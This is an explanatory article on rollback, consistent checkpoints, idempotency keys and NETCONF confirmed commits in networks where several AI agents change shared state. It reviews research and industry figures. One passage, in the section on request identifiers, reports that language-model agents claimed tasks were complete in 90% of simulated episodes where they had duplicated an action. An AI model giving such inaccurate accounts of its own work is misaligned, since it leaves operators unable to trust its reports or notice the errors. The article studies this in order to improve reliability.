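# Rollback and recovery in networks run by several AI agents at once

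## How AI agents operate networks and why recovery is hard

A computer network carries data between machines through routers, switches and radio stations. Its operators constantly change it to connect new customers and steer traffic around faulty lines. Any of these changes can break something, and recovery means returning the network to a working state. Engineers used to make nearly all of the changes by hand or with scripts, but software agents now make some of them. An agent is a program that observes the network, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In a language-model agent, a language model chooses the actions. Several agents may work on the same network at once. If each has changed something and the network then fails, it may be hard to tell which change to undo, or whether undoing it will help.

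### Configuration, routes and traffic

Every network device has a configuration, the settings that control, for example, which of its ports are on, which neighbours it exchanges routes with and which traffic it refuses. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, defines configuration as the data needed to take a device from its default state to the operational state its owner wants. Because these settings are ordinary data, a program can copy, compare and store them. NETCONF, an IETF protocol, lets software retrieve a device's configuration and upload a new one.

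Much of what a network does is not set in its configuration, though. A router calculates its routes partly from its own settings and partly from messages its neighbours send, and it recalculates them when a neighbour fails. The traffic on those routes depends on what users send. *RFC 8342* (Bjorklund, 2018), an internet standard, distinguishes the value that a user or application has set from the value the device is using. The two can differ, as when the configuration lists a port as switched on but the port is dead because someone has cut the cable.

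Reloading yesterday's configuration on a device restores its settings, but it restores yesterday's routes only if the neighbouring devices also behave as they did yesterday. It does not recover the packets that the network dropped in the meantime.

### Control loops and agents

Agents observe a network through telemetry, which includes counters, logs, alarms and maps of how devices connect. They act on it by editing configurations or by sending instructions to a controller, a central program that steers many devices. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of joining observation to action. Open-loop automation runs a fixed procedure without correcting for the result. Closed-loop automation measures the result and can make corrections in response. A nightly script that installs software on every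 router, whatever happens, is open-loop. A program that lowers an antenna's power, counts dropped calls and raises the power again if there are too many is closed-loop.

Closed loops are older than language models, and radio networks rely on them heavily. In an open radio access network, an operator can combine base-station equipment and software from different makers, and controllers host small control applications called xApps and rApps. xApps run loops of between ten milliseconds and one second, and might move a phone from a crowded cell to an emptier one. rApps run loops of a second or longer, and might decide which cells to switch off at night. An operator may install several of these applications from different suppliers, whose programmers may never have seen each other's code. Many contain no language model, but any that observes, decides and acts is still an agent.

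Language-model agents cover a wider range of work. The model receives a goal in ordinary language, picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent should respond when an online service turns slow after a routine update. The agent looks up recent changes and finds out who owns the service. It runs a few queries on logs and measurements, then proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or sending traffic elsewhere. The proposal goes through policy checks and then a canary, a trial on a small part of the system, with preset conditions for reversing the change.

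In the systems that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the language model mostly interprets requests, gathers evidence and drafts changes. Controllers, verification programs and change-management procedures then carry out the changes. This division helps recovery because every change passes through a point where someone can record it or refuse it.

Suppliers already describe teams of agents. In Cisco's *What is agentic operations (AgenticOps)?*, a monitoring agent notices that a branch office has slowed down, a diagnostic agent compares the anomaly with wireless logs, and a coordinating layer decides the next step under policy. An operator that buys its traffic software from one company and its energy-saving software from another may have no layer coordinating the two. Both programs still read and change shared state, which is everything that more than one agent can reach, such as device configurations,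 routes, and the DNS records that translate names into addresses.

### Rollback, undo, compensating action and roll forward

People who run networks often use "rollback" for almost any kind of repair, but a stricter definition is useful, as the example of an office router shows. At noon, an engineer records the router's configuration. At 12:10, an agent changes the DNS server address that the router gives to laptops, but enters the wrong one. At 12:20, a second agent adds a guest wireless network, which works well. Laptops that have picked up the wrong DNS address can no longer open websites.

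Rollback returns the system to an earlier recorded state. If the engineer loads the noon configuration, the correct DNS address comes back, but the guest network disappears even though nothing was wrong with it.

Undo reverses one change by applying its inverse, the action that restores what the change replaced. Here that means writing the old DNS address back into the router, which leaves the guest network in place.

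A compensating action is a new action that makes up for an effect nobody can undo. By the time the engineer has corrected the router, it has already sent the wrong address to thirty laptops, and no router setting can recall those messages. But the engineer can briefly disconnect each laptop so that it requests the address again and receives the right one.

Rolling forward means repairing the network into a new acceptable state instead of returning it to an old one. Suppose the first agent changed the router's DNS server address because the company had shut down the old server. Rollback and undo would then both restore the address of a server that no longer runs. The engineer has to enter the replacement server's address, correctly this time, which puts the router in a state it has never been in before.

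Rollback also needs preparation, even for a single change to a single device. Phillips (2026), in *From automated response to reasoning*, calls it best practice to back up a device before changing it, and adds that such steps can take a long time to automate and vary from device to device.

### What agents may change in late 2026

There is a good deal of published evidence that agents can find faults, and much less that they can fix them. Bilal and colleagues asked whether assurance, meaning the evidence and independent checks behind a system, keeps pace with the authority that operators give it. Their search, which ran to 28 August 2026, found 185 works, of which only 28 directly evaluate language models on network or IT operations. Thirteen of those 28 cover operational systems. Eight of the thirteen systems are read-only, including one simple assistant and seven that use tools to diagnose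 faults. The other five can propose changes or carry them out within limits, and four of them ran in controlled settings such as testbeds.

None of the thirteen evaluations followed a change from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback, and none demonstrated a rollback mechanism that outsiders had assessed. Bilal and colleagues call this a capability-assurance gap. The survey shows that there is little public evidence of working rollback, but it cannot show that no operator has it, because the sample is small and some companies describe their agents only in engineering reports or not at all.

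The industry association TM Forum grades network autonomy from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). At Level 4, the software observes, analyses, decides and executes, while people still help set the goal. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) stresses that each grade applies to one job in one part of the network, such as handling faults in the radio network. Operators' own figures can therefore make their networks look more advanced than they are. By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators.

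Autonomy levels are less clear for whole companies. In a TM Forum survey covering 80 companies, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. The same article cites an Accenture study that placed 79% of telecom companies at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum itself has found its scoring tool too subjective, so small differences between scores probably mean little.

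Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* averaged self-assessments that 45 telecom companies made between 2024 and 2026. Energy optimisation scored 3.9 out of 5, while network change management, which runs from setting up services to upgrading equipment, scored 1.9. That difference is large enough to take seriously. Bain attributes the low score to old support systems that span several suppliers and parts of the network. The scores measure how much operators have automated and don't directly measure safety. Like the survey, though, they suggest that automation is weakest in broad, irregular configuration changes.

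Narrow changes are another matter, and agents already make them on live networks:

- In Australia, an AI agent manages the throughput of NBN Co's fixed wireless network, where certain weather conditions bend radio signals and slow connections down. According to Ericsson (2026), which supplies the system, the agent predicts the trouble, isolates the cause and carries out fixes, including automated rollback, with no human involved in the standard flow. The fixed wireless service covers 800,000 homes and businesses.
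- In Denmark, software that saves energy in TDC NET's radio network has been live since May 2024. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* reports a cut of roughly 5% in the energy needed per gigabyte in the part of the network concerned.
- In the United States, T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, its chief technology officer told an industry congress, as Fierce Network reports.

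The Australian system is the most relevant to recovery because it uses an agent for rollback on a real network. But the evidence is a supplier's announcement, which gives no figures on how often the rollback ran or how well it worked. The announcement also covers only one service, so it provides little evidence about rollback when other agents have changed the same equipment.

Outside such niches, agents mostly advise. Pearce (2026) reported in November, in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, that operators use agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and that letting them make and execute decisions without people is a longer-term ambition. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), an executive at the French operator Orange describes a progression in which agents first assist, then recommend, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate work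 across the whole network.

Companies that run their own networks appear more willing to give AI autonomy. Desmond's *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (2026) covers a survey of 1,000 IT and network leaders by the equipment maker Cisco and the research firm Omdia. Of those surveyed, 56% would accept such a role only if a human approves the actions, and another 24% would accept it without oversight. The survey also found agents in production at 51% of organisations, but Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) gives this as a share of organisations that already use AI. About three-quarters of those surveyed do, so the share of all organisations would be roughly 38%. Cisco sells these tools, and other observers are more reserved. LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026) describes agents in company networks as still largely advisory, though autonomous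 systems are gaining ground, and EMA's *A Path Toward Trusting Agentic NetOps* (2026) found that few IT professionals fully trust the AI tools that manage their networks.

Respondents to the Cisco survey set conditions for trusting agents. Cisco lists explanations, approval gates, policy limits, ways to override the agent and tamper-proof audit trails, but not rollback. Approval is also a weaker safeguard than it looks when there are several agents, because a person who approves changes one at a time can approve three sensible changes that together bring down a service.

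### Three agents and two paths

That situation can arise even in a small network. Traffic of 8 Gbit/s (gigabits per second) flows from point A to point D. It can travel via B or C, and each path can carry 10 Gbit/s. At the start, all the traffic goes via B.

A false alarm then reports a fault on the path via B. The traffic agent, which keeps traffic away from faults, moves all 8 Gbit/s to the path via C. Later, an energy agent looking for unused equipment finds the links via B idle and puts them to sleep. A provisioning agent, which connects new customers, has a request for 2 Gbit/s. It sees 8 of 10 Gbit/s in use via C, concludes that 2 are free, and admits the customer there.

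| After this step | Load via B | Load via C | Links via B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 Gbit/s | 0 | awake |
| Traffic agent moves the traffic | 0 | 8 Gbit/s | awake |
| Energy agent saves power | 0 | 8 Gbit/s | asleep |
| Provisioning agent admits the customer | 0 | 10 Gbit/s | asleep |

The path via C is now full, so it drops packets whenever a burst of traffic overflows its routers' memory. Both old and new customers begin to notice. No agent has malfunctioned. Each did its job with the information it had, but the second and third acted on a situation that the first had created. This is one of several ways in which agents can interfere with each other.

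Suppose the operator has a copy of every configuration from before the alarm. Loading all of them would restore the old arrangement but cut off a customer who has just been promised a service. Reversing the traffic agent's change would send 8 Gbit/s back via B, where the links are in sleep mode. Disconnecting the new customer would stop the losses, but the network would still depend on a single path because of a fault that never existed. The operator has to decide which of the three changes to reverse, in what order, and which to keep.

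## What a known good state is and how to record one

The operator of that small network could load the configurations saved before the false alarm, but only if they are still good. "Good" needs a definition that a program can check. One workable definition starts with a list of invariants, which are requirements that every state must meet, such as "no traffic goes round in a loop". A known good state is then a recorded state that passed a check of those invariants at a stated time.

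### Good at a stated time

Suppose the operator checks four invariants at 09:00, before the false alarm:

- Traffic from A reaches D.
- No path carries more than its 10 Gbit/s.
- Every customer with a contract has service.
- If one path fails, the other can take over.

All four hold, so the 09:00 configuration is recorded as good. By the afternoon it may be unusable, even though the file hasn't changed. If traffic has grown from 8 to 11 Gbit/s, loading the configuration would put all 11 on the path via B, which can carry only 10. If a router at B has broken down, the traffic would not reach its destination. A customer who joined at 11:00 would lose service.

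A configuration is good if every invariant holds, which depends on both its settings and outside conditions, including the traffic, the working hardware and the list of customers. The morning check establishes that the settings were good at 09:00, but the same settings may not be good at 15:00 because the outside conditions may have changed.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a test of this kind to agents restored from checkpoints. They ran 347 tasks, involving terminal commands, databases and a simulated household, on each of five agent frameworks (software for building and running agents), and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of the 1,735 runs. In 198 runs, the checkpoint depended on something outside the agent that had changed since the checkpoint was saved. The tasks ran in isolated test environments, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast a saved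 network configuration goes out of date.

The definition also depends on a complete list of invariants. After the provisioning agent admits its customer, the capacity invariant still holds, with exactly 10 Gbit/s on the path via C, although customers are already noticing losses. Only the fourth invariant fails, because the links via B are asleep. Without that invariant, an automatic checker would have recorded this state as good. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027), a paper on coordinating several agents, describes a similar miss in a programming example. Two agents write to the same test file, one silently overwrites the other's set-up, and the tests still pass.

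The newest checkpoint is not always the best one to restore. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe an agent that saves an approved document as checkpoint A and an experimental edit as checkpoint B. The edit fails a required check, and then a tool call fails. A program that always restores the latest checkpoint would pick B. Zhang and Liu would restore the newest state that current evidence supports, and they decide again at each failure because an approval can expire. They also make permission to continue depend on the next action. Checkpoint A may still be a sound document, but an unconfirmed request to an outside system can make a retry unsafe. In their file tests, a system could restore a rejected version exactly, repair it and finish the task, so a finished task is weak evidence that the recovery started from the right state.

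A record of a network's known good state includes the settings, the invariants, the results of the checks, the time, and the conditions at that time. Before loading the settings, the operator can run the same checks against current conditions.

### Three kinds of state

The agents' work depends on more than device settings. Mraz and colleagues divide the state of a multi-agent system into three scopes, according to who can observe it, how to revert it and whether anyone can reproduce it after a failure. This table adds network examples to their scheme.

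| Scope | Network example | Who can observe it | How to revert it | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own state | The text the model is working from; an unsent draft of a configuration | That agent | Restore a snapshot of its working environment | Files can be rebuilt, but the model's working text cannot |
| The coordinator's state | The plan, the status of each task, identifiers of requests | The coordinator | Directly, since the coordinator owns it | From its log |
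| External state | Router configurations, DNS records, another operator's ordering system | Everyone with access | Cancel a change that is still provisional; otherwise take a compensating action | Repeat the request, if repeating it is harmless |

The agent's own state includes its context, the text a language model takes as input when it chooses the next action. That text contains the model's earlier outputs, which another run would not reproduce exactly. If a traffic agent rules out two of three possible routes and then crashes before changing anything, the routers are unaffected but hold no record of which routes it ruled out, so a replacement agent has to work that out again.

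Most tools save only part of this. Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems and sorted them by what they restore. LangGraph saves the framework's own records, such as messages and pending steps. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project's files. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated virtual environments, saves files, memory and running programs together. In 1,166 of 1,735 runs, the restored checkpoint lacked internal state that mattered to the rest of the task. This never happened with E2B, but its snapshots cover only the virtual environment, so they don't include the state of a router outside it.

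Rewinding the conversation is weaker still. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from an agent's prompt does not undo a file write or a request that has already been sent. The server that runs the model can also keep traces of the removed turns, because it stores intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. The paper cites an audit of 63 cases. In 25 of them, such traces of an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

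An agent's context is also hard to certify as good, because mistakes enter it early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A language model annotated the errors, and the runs involved answering questions and programming, so the proportions may differ for network agents, but restoring a faulty plan would still be a problem.

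Few researchers have studied this part of the problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

### Checkpoints that do not fit together

If several agents each save their own state, every copy may be accurate but the copies may still be useless as a set. Suppose a traffic agent and a provisioning agent share 10 Gbit/s of spare capacity. The traffic agent holds 6 Gbit/s and the provisioning agent holds 4, and either can transfer some of its share to the other by sending a message.

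The traffic agent saves a checkpoint showing 6 Gbit/s, then hands 2 Gbit/s to the provisioning agent, which already holds 4. The provisioning agent then saves a checkpoint that also shows 6 Gbit/s. If the operator restores both checkpoints, the agents together hold 12 Gbit/s when only 10 exist, and they may promise customers more than the links can carry. If the traffic agent instead saves after sending and the provisioning agent saves before receiving, both checkpoints show 4 Gbit/s. Restoring them loses 2 Gbit/s, because neither checkpoint includes the message in transit.

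A global checkpoint is a set of checkpoints, one from each participant. It is consistent if it includes the cause of every effect it records. So if one agent's checkpoint shows that it received a message, the sender's checkpoint must show that the message was sent. The pair that adds up to 12 breaks this rule. The pair that adds up to 8 follows it, but the record is complete only if someone also saves the message in transit.

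Agents can break the rule without exchanging messages, because they also affect each other through shared state. When the traffic agent moved all its traffic to C and the energy agent then found B idle, the routers in effect carried a message from one agent to the other. A checkpoint of the energy agent with B asleep is therefore inconsistent with a checkpoint of the traffic agent with all its traffic on B.

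Wu and colleagues found inconsistent checkpoints in 489 of their 1,735 runs. All came from two tools, Cline and Hermes, which save files but can restore them to a different point from the conversation. This happened in about seven in ten of the two tools' 694 runs. In the paper's example, an agent repairs a file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. After the restore, the note is still there but the file is the unrepaired version. A network agent could similarly keep a note that a configuration passed verification while the router holds an earlier version.

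### Taking a snapshot while the agents keep working

The simplest way to get a consistent set is to stop all the agents, let outstanding messages arrive, save everything and start again. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to avoid the stop. Their algorithm assumes that every message arrives and that messages on one channel arrive in the order in which they left. It adds a special message, the marker, and works as follows:

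1. Any participant can start. It records its own state and immediately sends a marker on each outgoing channel, ahead of any further messages. It also begins noting the messages that reach it on each incoming channel.
2. A participant that receives its first marker records its own state and notes the channel on which the marker came as empty. It sends markers on all its outgoing channels and begins noting messages on its other incoming channels.
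3. When a later marker arrives on another channel, the participant stops noting messages there. The messages it has noted on that channel since recording its own state are the ones that were in transit.
4. The snapshot is complete when every participant has received a marker on every incoming channel. Someone then collects the pieces.

In the capacity example, the traffic agent starts the snapshot:

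| Event | Traffic agent holds | Provisioning agent holds | Added to the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | |
| Traffic agent records its state and sends a marker | 6 | 4 | Traffic agent: 6 |
| Traffic agent hands over 2 | 4 | 4 | |
| Provisioning agent, before the marker arrives, hands over 3 | 4 | 1 | |
| Marker reaches the provisioning agent, which records its state and sends a marker back | 4 | 1 | Provisioning agent: 1; nothing in transit to it |
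| The 3 reach the traffic agent | 7 | 1 | In transit to the traffic agent: 3 |
| The 2 reach the provisioning agent | 7 | 3 | |
| Marker reaches the traffic agent | 7 | 3 | Complete: 6 + 1 + 3 = 10 |

The total is right because messages arrive in the order they were sent. The traffic agent sent its marker before it sent the 2 Gbit/s, so the provisioning agent had to record its state before the 2 Gbit/s arrived. The snapshot therefore cannot show a message as received unless it also shows it as sent.

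The recorded combination of 6, 1 and 3 in transit never existed, because the traffic agent was down to 4 by the time the provisioning agent was down to 1. But it could have existed if the provisioning agent had sent its 3 slightly earlier, and the system could have gone on from there to its current state, which is all a restart needs. After a restore, the operator delivers the 3 Gbit/s in transit to the traffic agent, which then holds 9, while the provisioning agent holds 1.

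### The domino effect

If agents save checkpoints on their own schedules, one failure can cost them all their work. Randell (1975), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, described how one rollback forces another, which forces a third, until everyone is back at the beginning. This became known as the domino effect. Two agents are enough to produce it:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Both agents save their starting state |
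| 09:10 | Provisioning agent sends message 1 to the traffic agent |
| 09:20 | Traffic agent saves a checkpoint |
| 09:30 | Traffic agent sends message 2 |
| 09:40 | Provisioning agent saves a checkpoint |
| 09:50 | Provisioning agent sends message 3 |
| 10:00 | Traffic agent saves a checkpoint |
| 10:10 | Traffic agent sends message 4 |
| 10:20 | Provisioning agent saves a checkpoint |
| 10:30 | Traffic agent fails |

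Each message arrives instantly. The traffic agent returns to its latest checkpoint, from 10:00, before it sent message 4. The provisioning agent has already received that message and acted on it, and its 10:20 checkpoint includes the receipt, so it must go back to 09:40. That undoes the sending of message 3, which the traffic agent's 10:00 checkpoint records as received, so the traffic agent must go back to 09:20. This undoes the sending of message 2, so the provisioning agent must return to 09:00. Message 1 is then undone as well, so the traffic agent must also return to 09:00.

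The agents saved four checkpoints after the start, but none of them helped, so the agents lost ninety minutes of work to one failure. If both agents had saved a consistent pair of checkpoints at 10:00, they would have lost thirty minutes.

Shared state makes it harder to trace how one agent's rollback forces another to roll back. If two agents affect each other by writing and reading router settings, neither has a list of messages to show how far the other must go back. Someone has to record what each agent read, which Mraz and colleagues call tracking the footprints of tasks.

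### Three ways to save, and what suits a router

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) compares the main ways of preparing programs for a restart. It covers ordinary distributed programs, but the choices are the same for agents.

With uncoordinated checkpointing, each participant chooses when to save its state, for example when it has little to save. This avoids the work of coordinating, but recovery takes more work because someone has to trace the messages to find the latest set of checkpoints that are consistent with each other. Participants must also keep many old checkpoints, since they do not know which they will need, and the domino effect may make all of them useless.

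Coordinated checkpointing produces a consistent set of checkpoints from the outset, either by pausing the participants or by using a method such as Chandy and Lamport's. Recovery is simple, there is no domino effect, and the system only has to keep one complete set. However, every participant has to take part in each checkpoint. A system that must never withdraw a result also has to complete a new global checkpoint before releasing that result externally, which causes delay.

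In log-based recovery, each participant keeps checkpoints and also logs every event whose outcome it could not have predicted, such as the arrival of a message. After a crash, it restores its checkpoint and replays the log to return to its state just before the crash. The other participants can often continue uninterrupted. Writing each entry to disk before acting on the event is safer but slow. Writing entries later is faster, but a crash can destroy the last few, and any participant that has acted on their consequences must then roll back too. The method assumes that a program given the same logged events will do the same thing again.

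These schemes only partly suit routers. E2B briefly pauses the virtual environment while it takes a snapshot, but an operator cannot pause routers that are carrying customers' traffic. Ordinary routing protocols also don't send snapshot markers.

Much of a router's state does not need saving, because routers recalculate their routes and programs that need every packet usually resend lost ones. An operator mainly has to save the settings and the records of the agents and their coordinator, which requires pausing the agents but not the traffic. The coordinator stops all changes, waits for outstanding ones to finish, copies every configuration and then lets the agents continue. It should also record the routes and loads at that moment as evidence that the invariants held, although an operator cannot restore them.

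A supplier's program that does not follow the coordinator's instructions may still change something during the copying. Reading all the configurations twice, and starting again if any differ, catches most of this interference but misses a setting that changed and changed back between the two readings. The argument for pausing agents instead of routers is based on how routing works, and none of the agent experiments in this section tested that approach on a network.

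### Why a restored agent does not repeat its steps

Log-based recovery assumes that a restored program will repeat what it did before, but a language-model agent often doesn't. The model usually picks its words partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero does not fully solve the problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding in the graphics processors running the model can still change the text from one run to the next.

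Wu and colleagues measured the effect by restoring a checkpoint and rerunning the following steps three times under the same conditions. In 1,174 of their 1,735 runs (67.7%), at least one repetition differed in a way that could affect the outcome of the task. Agents diverged more easily when the saved state left open what to do next, what counted as success or what the environment contained. The team also counted 1,357 expressions in the agents' records whose meaning depends on the moment, such as "now" and "current state". An agent that resumes at 15:00 with an earlier note about the "current" load can apply the wrong figure. Including the time in the note, as in "Load at 09:00: 8 Gbit/s", avoids this error.

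Small differences matter when the agent has already sent a request to another system. Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent transfer money through a simulated bank, which recognised duplicates by their reference numbers. The agent made up a reference, sent the transfer and crashed. The framework restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then made up a different reference and sent the transfer again, and the bank accepted it as new. The duplicate transfer went through in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without.

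An agent that orders a 2 Gbit/s circuit from another operator could order it twice in the same way. Ten trials with one model and a simulated bank cannot show how often this happens in practice. But the mechanism does not depend on banking, and Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

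Saving an agent's progress more often does not guarantee that the saved progress matches what the agent has done. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the outside action and the save. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the saved progress showed an action as done when it had never happened.

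### Request identifiers

A common remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request. If a server receives the same key twice, it carries out the request once and answers the repeat with the original result. An agent that is unsure whether its request was carried out can then safely resend it with the same key.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how much such keys help. The study covers lost and late replies rather than restores, but in both cases the agent doesn't know whether its request took effect. Li ran nine language models through 25,930 simulated episodes involving services such as billing, email and software deployment. When the server had carried out the request and only the reply was missing, the strongest models checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated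 it in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the original arrived.

Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that a timed-out request takes effect exactly once. The request may have been lost, or it may still take effect later, and until it does, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost must at some point send it again. If the original was delayed long enough, the agent will resend in that case too, and the action happens twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of episodes. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour raised the rate only to 84%.

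With keys, an agent can repeat a request without needing to know whether the first one went through. When Li let every service accept keys, agents used them in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key after a late request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the second. People would have had trouble noticing these mistakes, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

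Keeping the same key after a restore is difficult because the restore erases any key the agent chose after the checkpoint. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, proposes calculating the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time interval. This works if the agent repeats its request word for word within the interval, but a restored agent that writes "2 Gbit/s" where it earlier wrote "2000 Mbit/s", or that resumes an hour later, gets a different key.

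Mraz and colleagues propose deriving keys from an identifier that the coordinator gives to the whole task, which does not depend on the model's wording. The coordinator must also track which action within the task each request belongs to. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that this link is necessary. The tool's name and the text of the call are not enough to recover it. For example, "Add 2 Gbit/s for customer 7" may be a repeat of an earlier order or a second order the customer placed.

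The server must also reserve a request's key as soon as it accepts the request. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), one simulated server checks each incoming key only against completed requests. If the original request is still pending, a repeat with the same key can finish first, and the original then takes effect as well. Keys expire, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns against assuming that a retry is safe because its key has expired.

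### Logs of outputs and outcomes

The other remedy is to make the agent repeatable by logging everything it could not reproduce. Mraz and colleagues propose that the coordinator store every model output and every reply from a tool. A restored agent then reads its earlier outputs from the log and generates new ones only from the point of failure. This is log-based recovery, with the model's outputs treated as unpredictable events. It suits recovery from a crash, but if the fault was the model's own decision, replaying the log repeats that decision.

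*ACRFence* proposes a more flexible method for agents that a user has rewound to try something else. The system logs irreversible actions, and a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same thing as a logged one, the system returns the old reply without repeating the action. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. The paper tests the problem but not this solution, and the second model could misjudge a request.

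A log can also lack the entry confirming an action that has already happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this gap by interrupting an agent system at chosen moments, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. The agents added alerts, updated tickets and changed the status of cases in a test database. The full system kept a durable log of intended and completed actions, used stable keys and, after a crash, checked the target to find out what had happened. Among 200 crashes and replays, it never repeated an action, while simpler versions repeated actions 117 times.

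Xu then turned off querying of the target. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that occurred after an action had taken effect, the system could not determine whether it had. Keys prevent duplicates, but somebody still has to establish whether the original action succeeded. The full system was also slower, handling only about a seventh as many actions in the same time as the least protected version.

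Asking the target does not always show whether an action took effect. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that "not found" can mean that the request failed, is still running, or has finished but is not yet visible. After a crash, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) therefore keeps any action without a confirmed outcome marked as unknown. The system may look up a receipt if the provider offers one, but it may not simply send the request again.

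Repeating a network change can do harm when several agents are at work, even if the change only sets a value. Many network changes are of this kind, and they look safer to repeat than bank transfers, which add to a value. For example, writing the same DNS address into a router twice leaves the same address there. But suppose the traffic agent sends "use the path via B" and crashes before it receives confirmation. While it is down, another agent finds a fault on B and moves the traffic to C. When the traffic agent recovers, it repeats its request, and the router sends the traffic back to the faulty path. An idempotency key would stop the router from carrying out the request again, but the agent would then receive the old success reply although the traffic now runs via C. The agent has to read the current route before deciding whether its old request still makes sense.

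## Network changes that take effect completely or not at all

Even if an agent reads the current route before repeating an old request, another agent may change the route before the first agent writes to it. Database engineers addressed the same problem decades ago with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. This property is called atomicity. Suppose that connecting a customer requires setting an address, a speed limit and a filter against unwanted traffic on a router. If the router accepts the address but rejects the filter, the customer is online without protection. An atomic change would have left the customer offline, which is easier to notice.

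Isolation protects agents that work at the same time from each other's unfinished changes. Its strictest form, serializability, ensures that the result is the same as if the agents had worked one after another in some order.

Neither property guarantees a good result. The three agents in the network between A and D worked one after another and completed every change, but they still left it with one full path and no spare. Someone therefore has to check the invariants before a change becomes final, and many network devices allow this.

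### One agent changes one router

The NETCONF standard, by Enns (2011), in *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*, distinguishes the running configuration, which is in force, from the candidate configuration, a draft that an agent can edit without affecting traffic. The candidate and several of the features below are optional, and each device announces which ones it supports when an agent connects. Suppose the traffic agent wants router A to use the path via B again:

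1. The agent locks the running and candidate configurations. The router must then refuse changes from everyone else, including people typing commands. It denies the lock if someone else holds one, if the candidate already contains uncommitted edits, or if another session is in the middle of step 4.
2. The agent edits the candidate.
3. The agent asks the router to validate the candidate. The router must at least catch syntax errors, and it may catch others, such as a reference to a filter that nobody has defined.
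4. The agent sends a confirmed commit. The router puts the candidate into force and starts a timer, which runs for ten minutes unless the agent chooses another value. If the router cannot apply every edit, it must leave the running configuration as it was.
5. The agent tests the network, for example by checking that traffic from A reaches D, and then sends an ordinary commit to confirm the change.
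6. Some routers load a separate start-up configuration when they boot. On those, the agent copies the new settings there, because the next reboot would otherwise bring back the old ones. It then releases the locks.

If no confirmation arrives before the timer expires, the router restores the configuration from before step 4. It does the same if the agent's session ends or the router reboots in the meantime. The agent can also cancel the change.

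Agents get weaker guarantees if they skip the candidate configuration and edit the running configuration directly, which some devices allow. By default, the device stops at the first error and does not have to undo the changes it has already applied. The agent can request a rollback on error if the device supports it, but the rollback may also fail, and Enns defines an error message for that case.

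### Why the timer helps an agent that has cut itself off

The timer is most valuable when a change breaks management access, the connection through which agents and operators reach the device. Suppose the traffic agent's messages to router A travel over the route it has just changed, and the new route leads into links that are asleep. Neither the agent nor a human using the same connection can send a correction, but the router still reverts because no confirmation arrives before the timer expires.

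Normally the confirmation must come from the session that made the change. An agent can instead attach a token to the confirmed commit, and any session that presents the token can then confirm the change. This lets the agent log in again before confirming, which tests whether new management connections still work. But the router no longer reverts as soon as the original session drops, so a failed change stays in place until the timer runs out.

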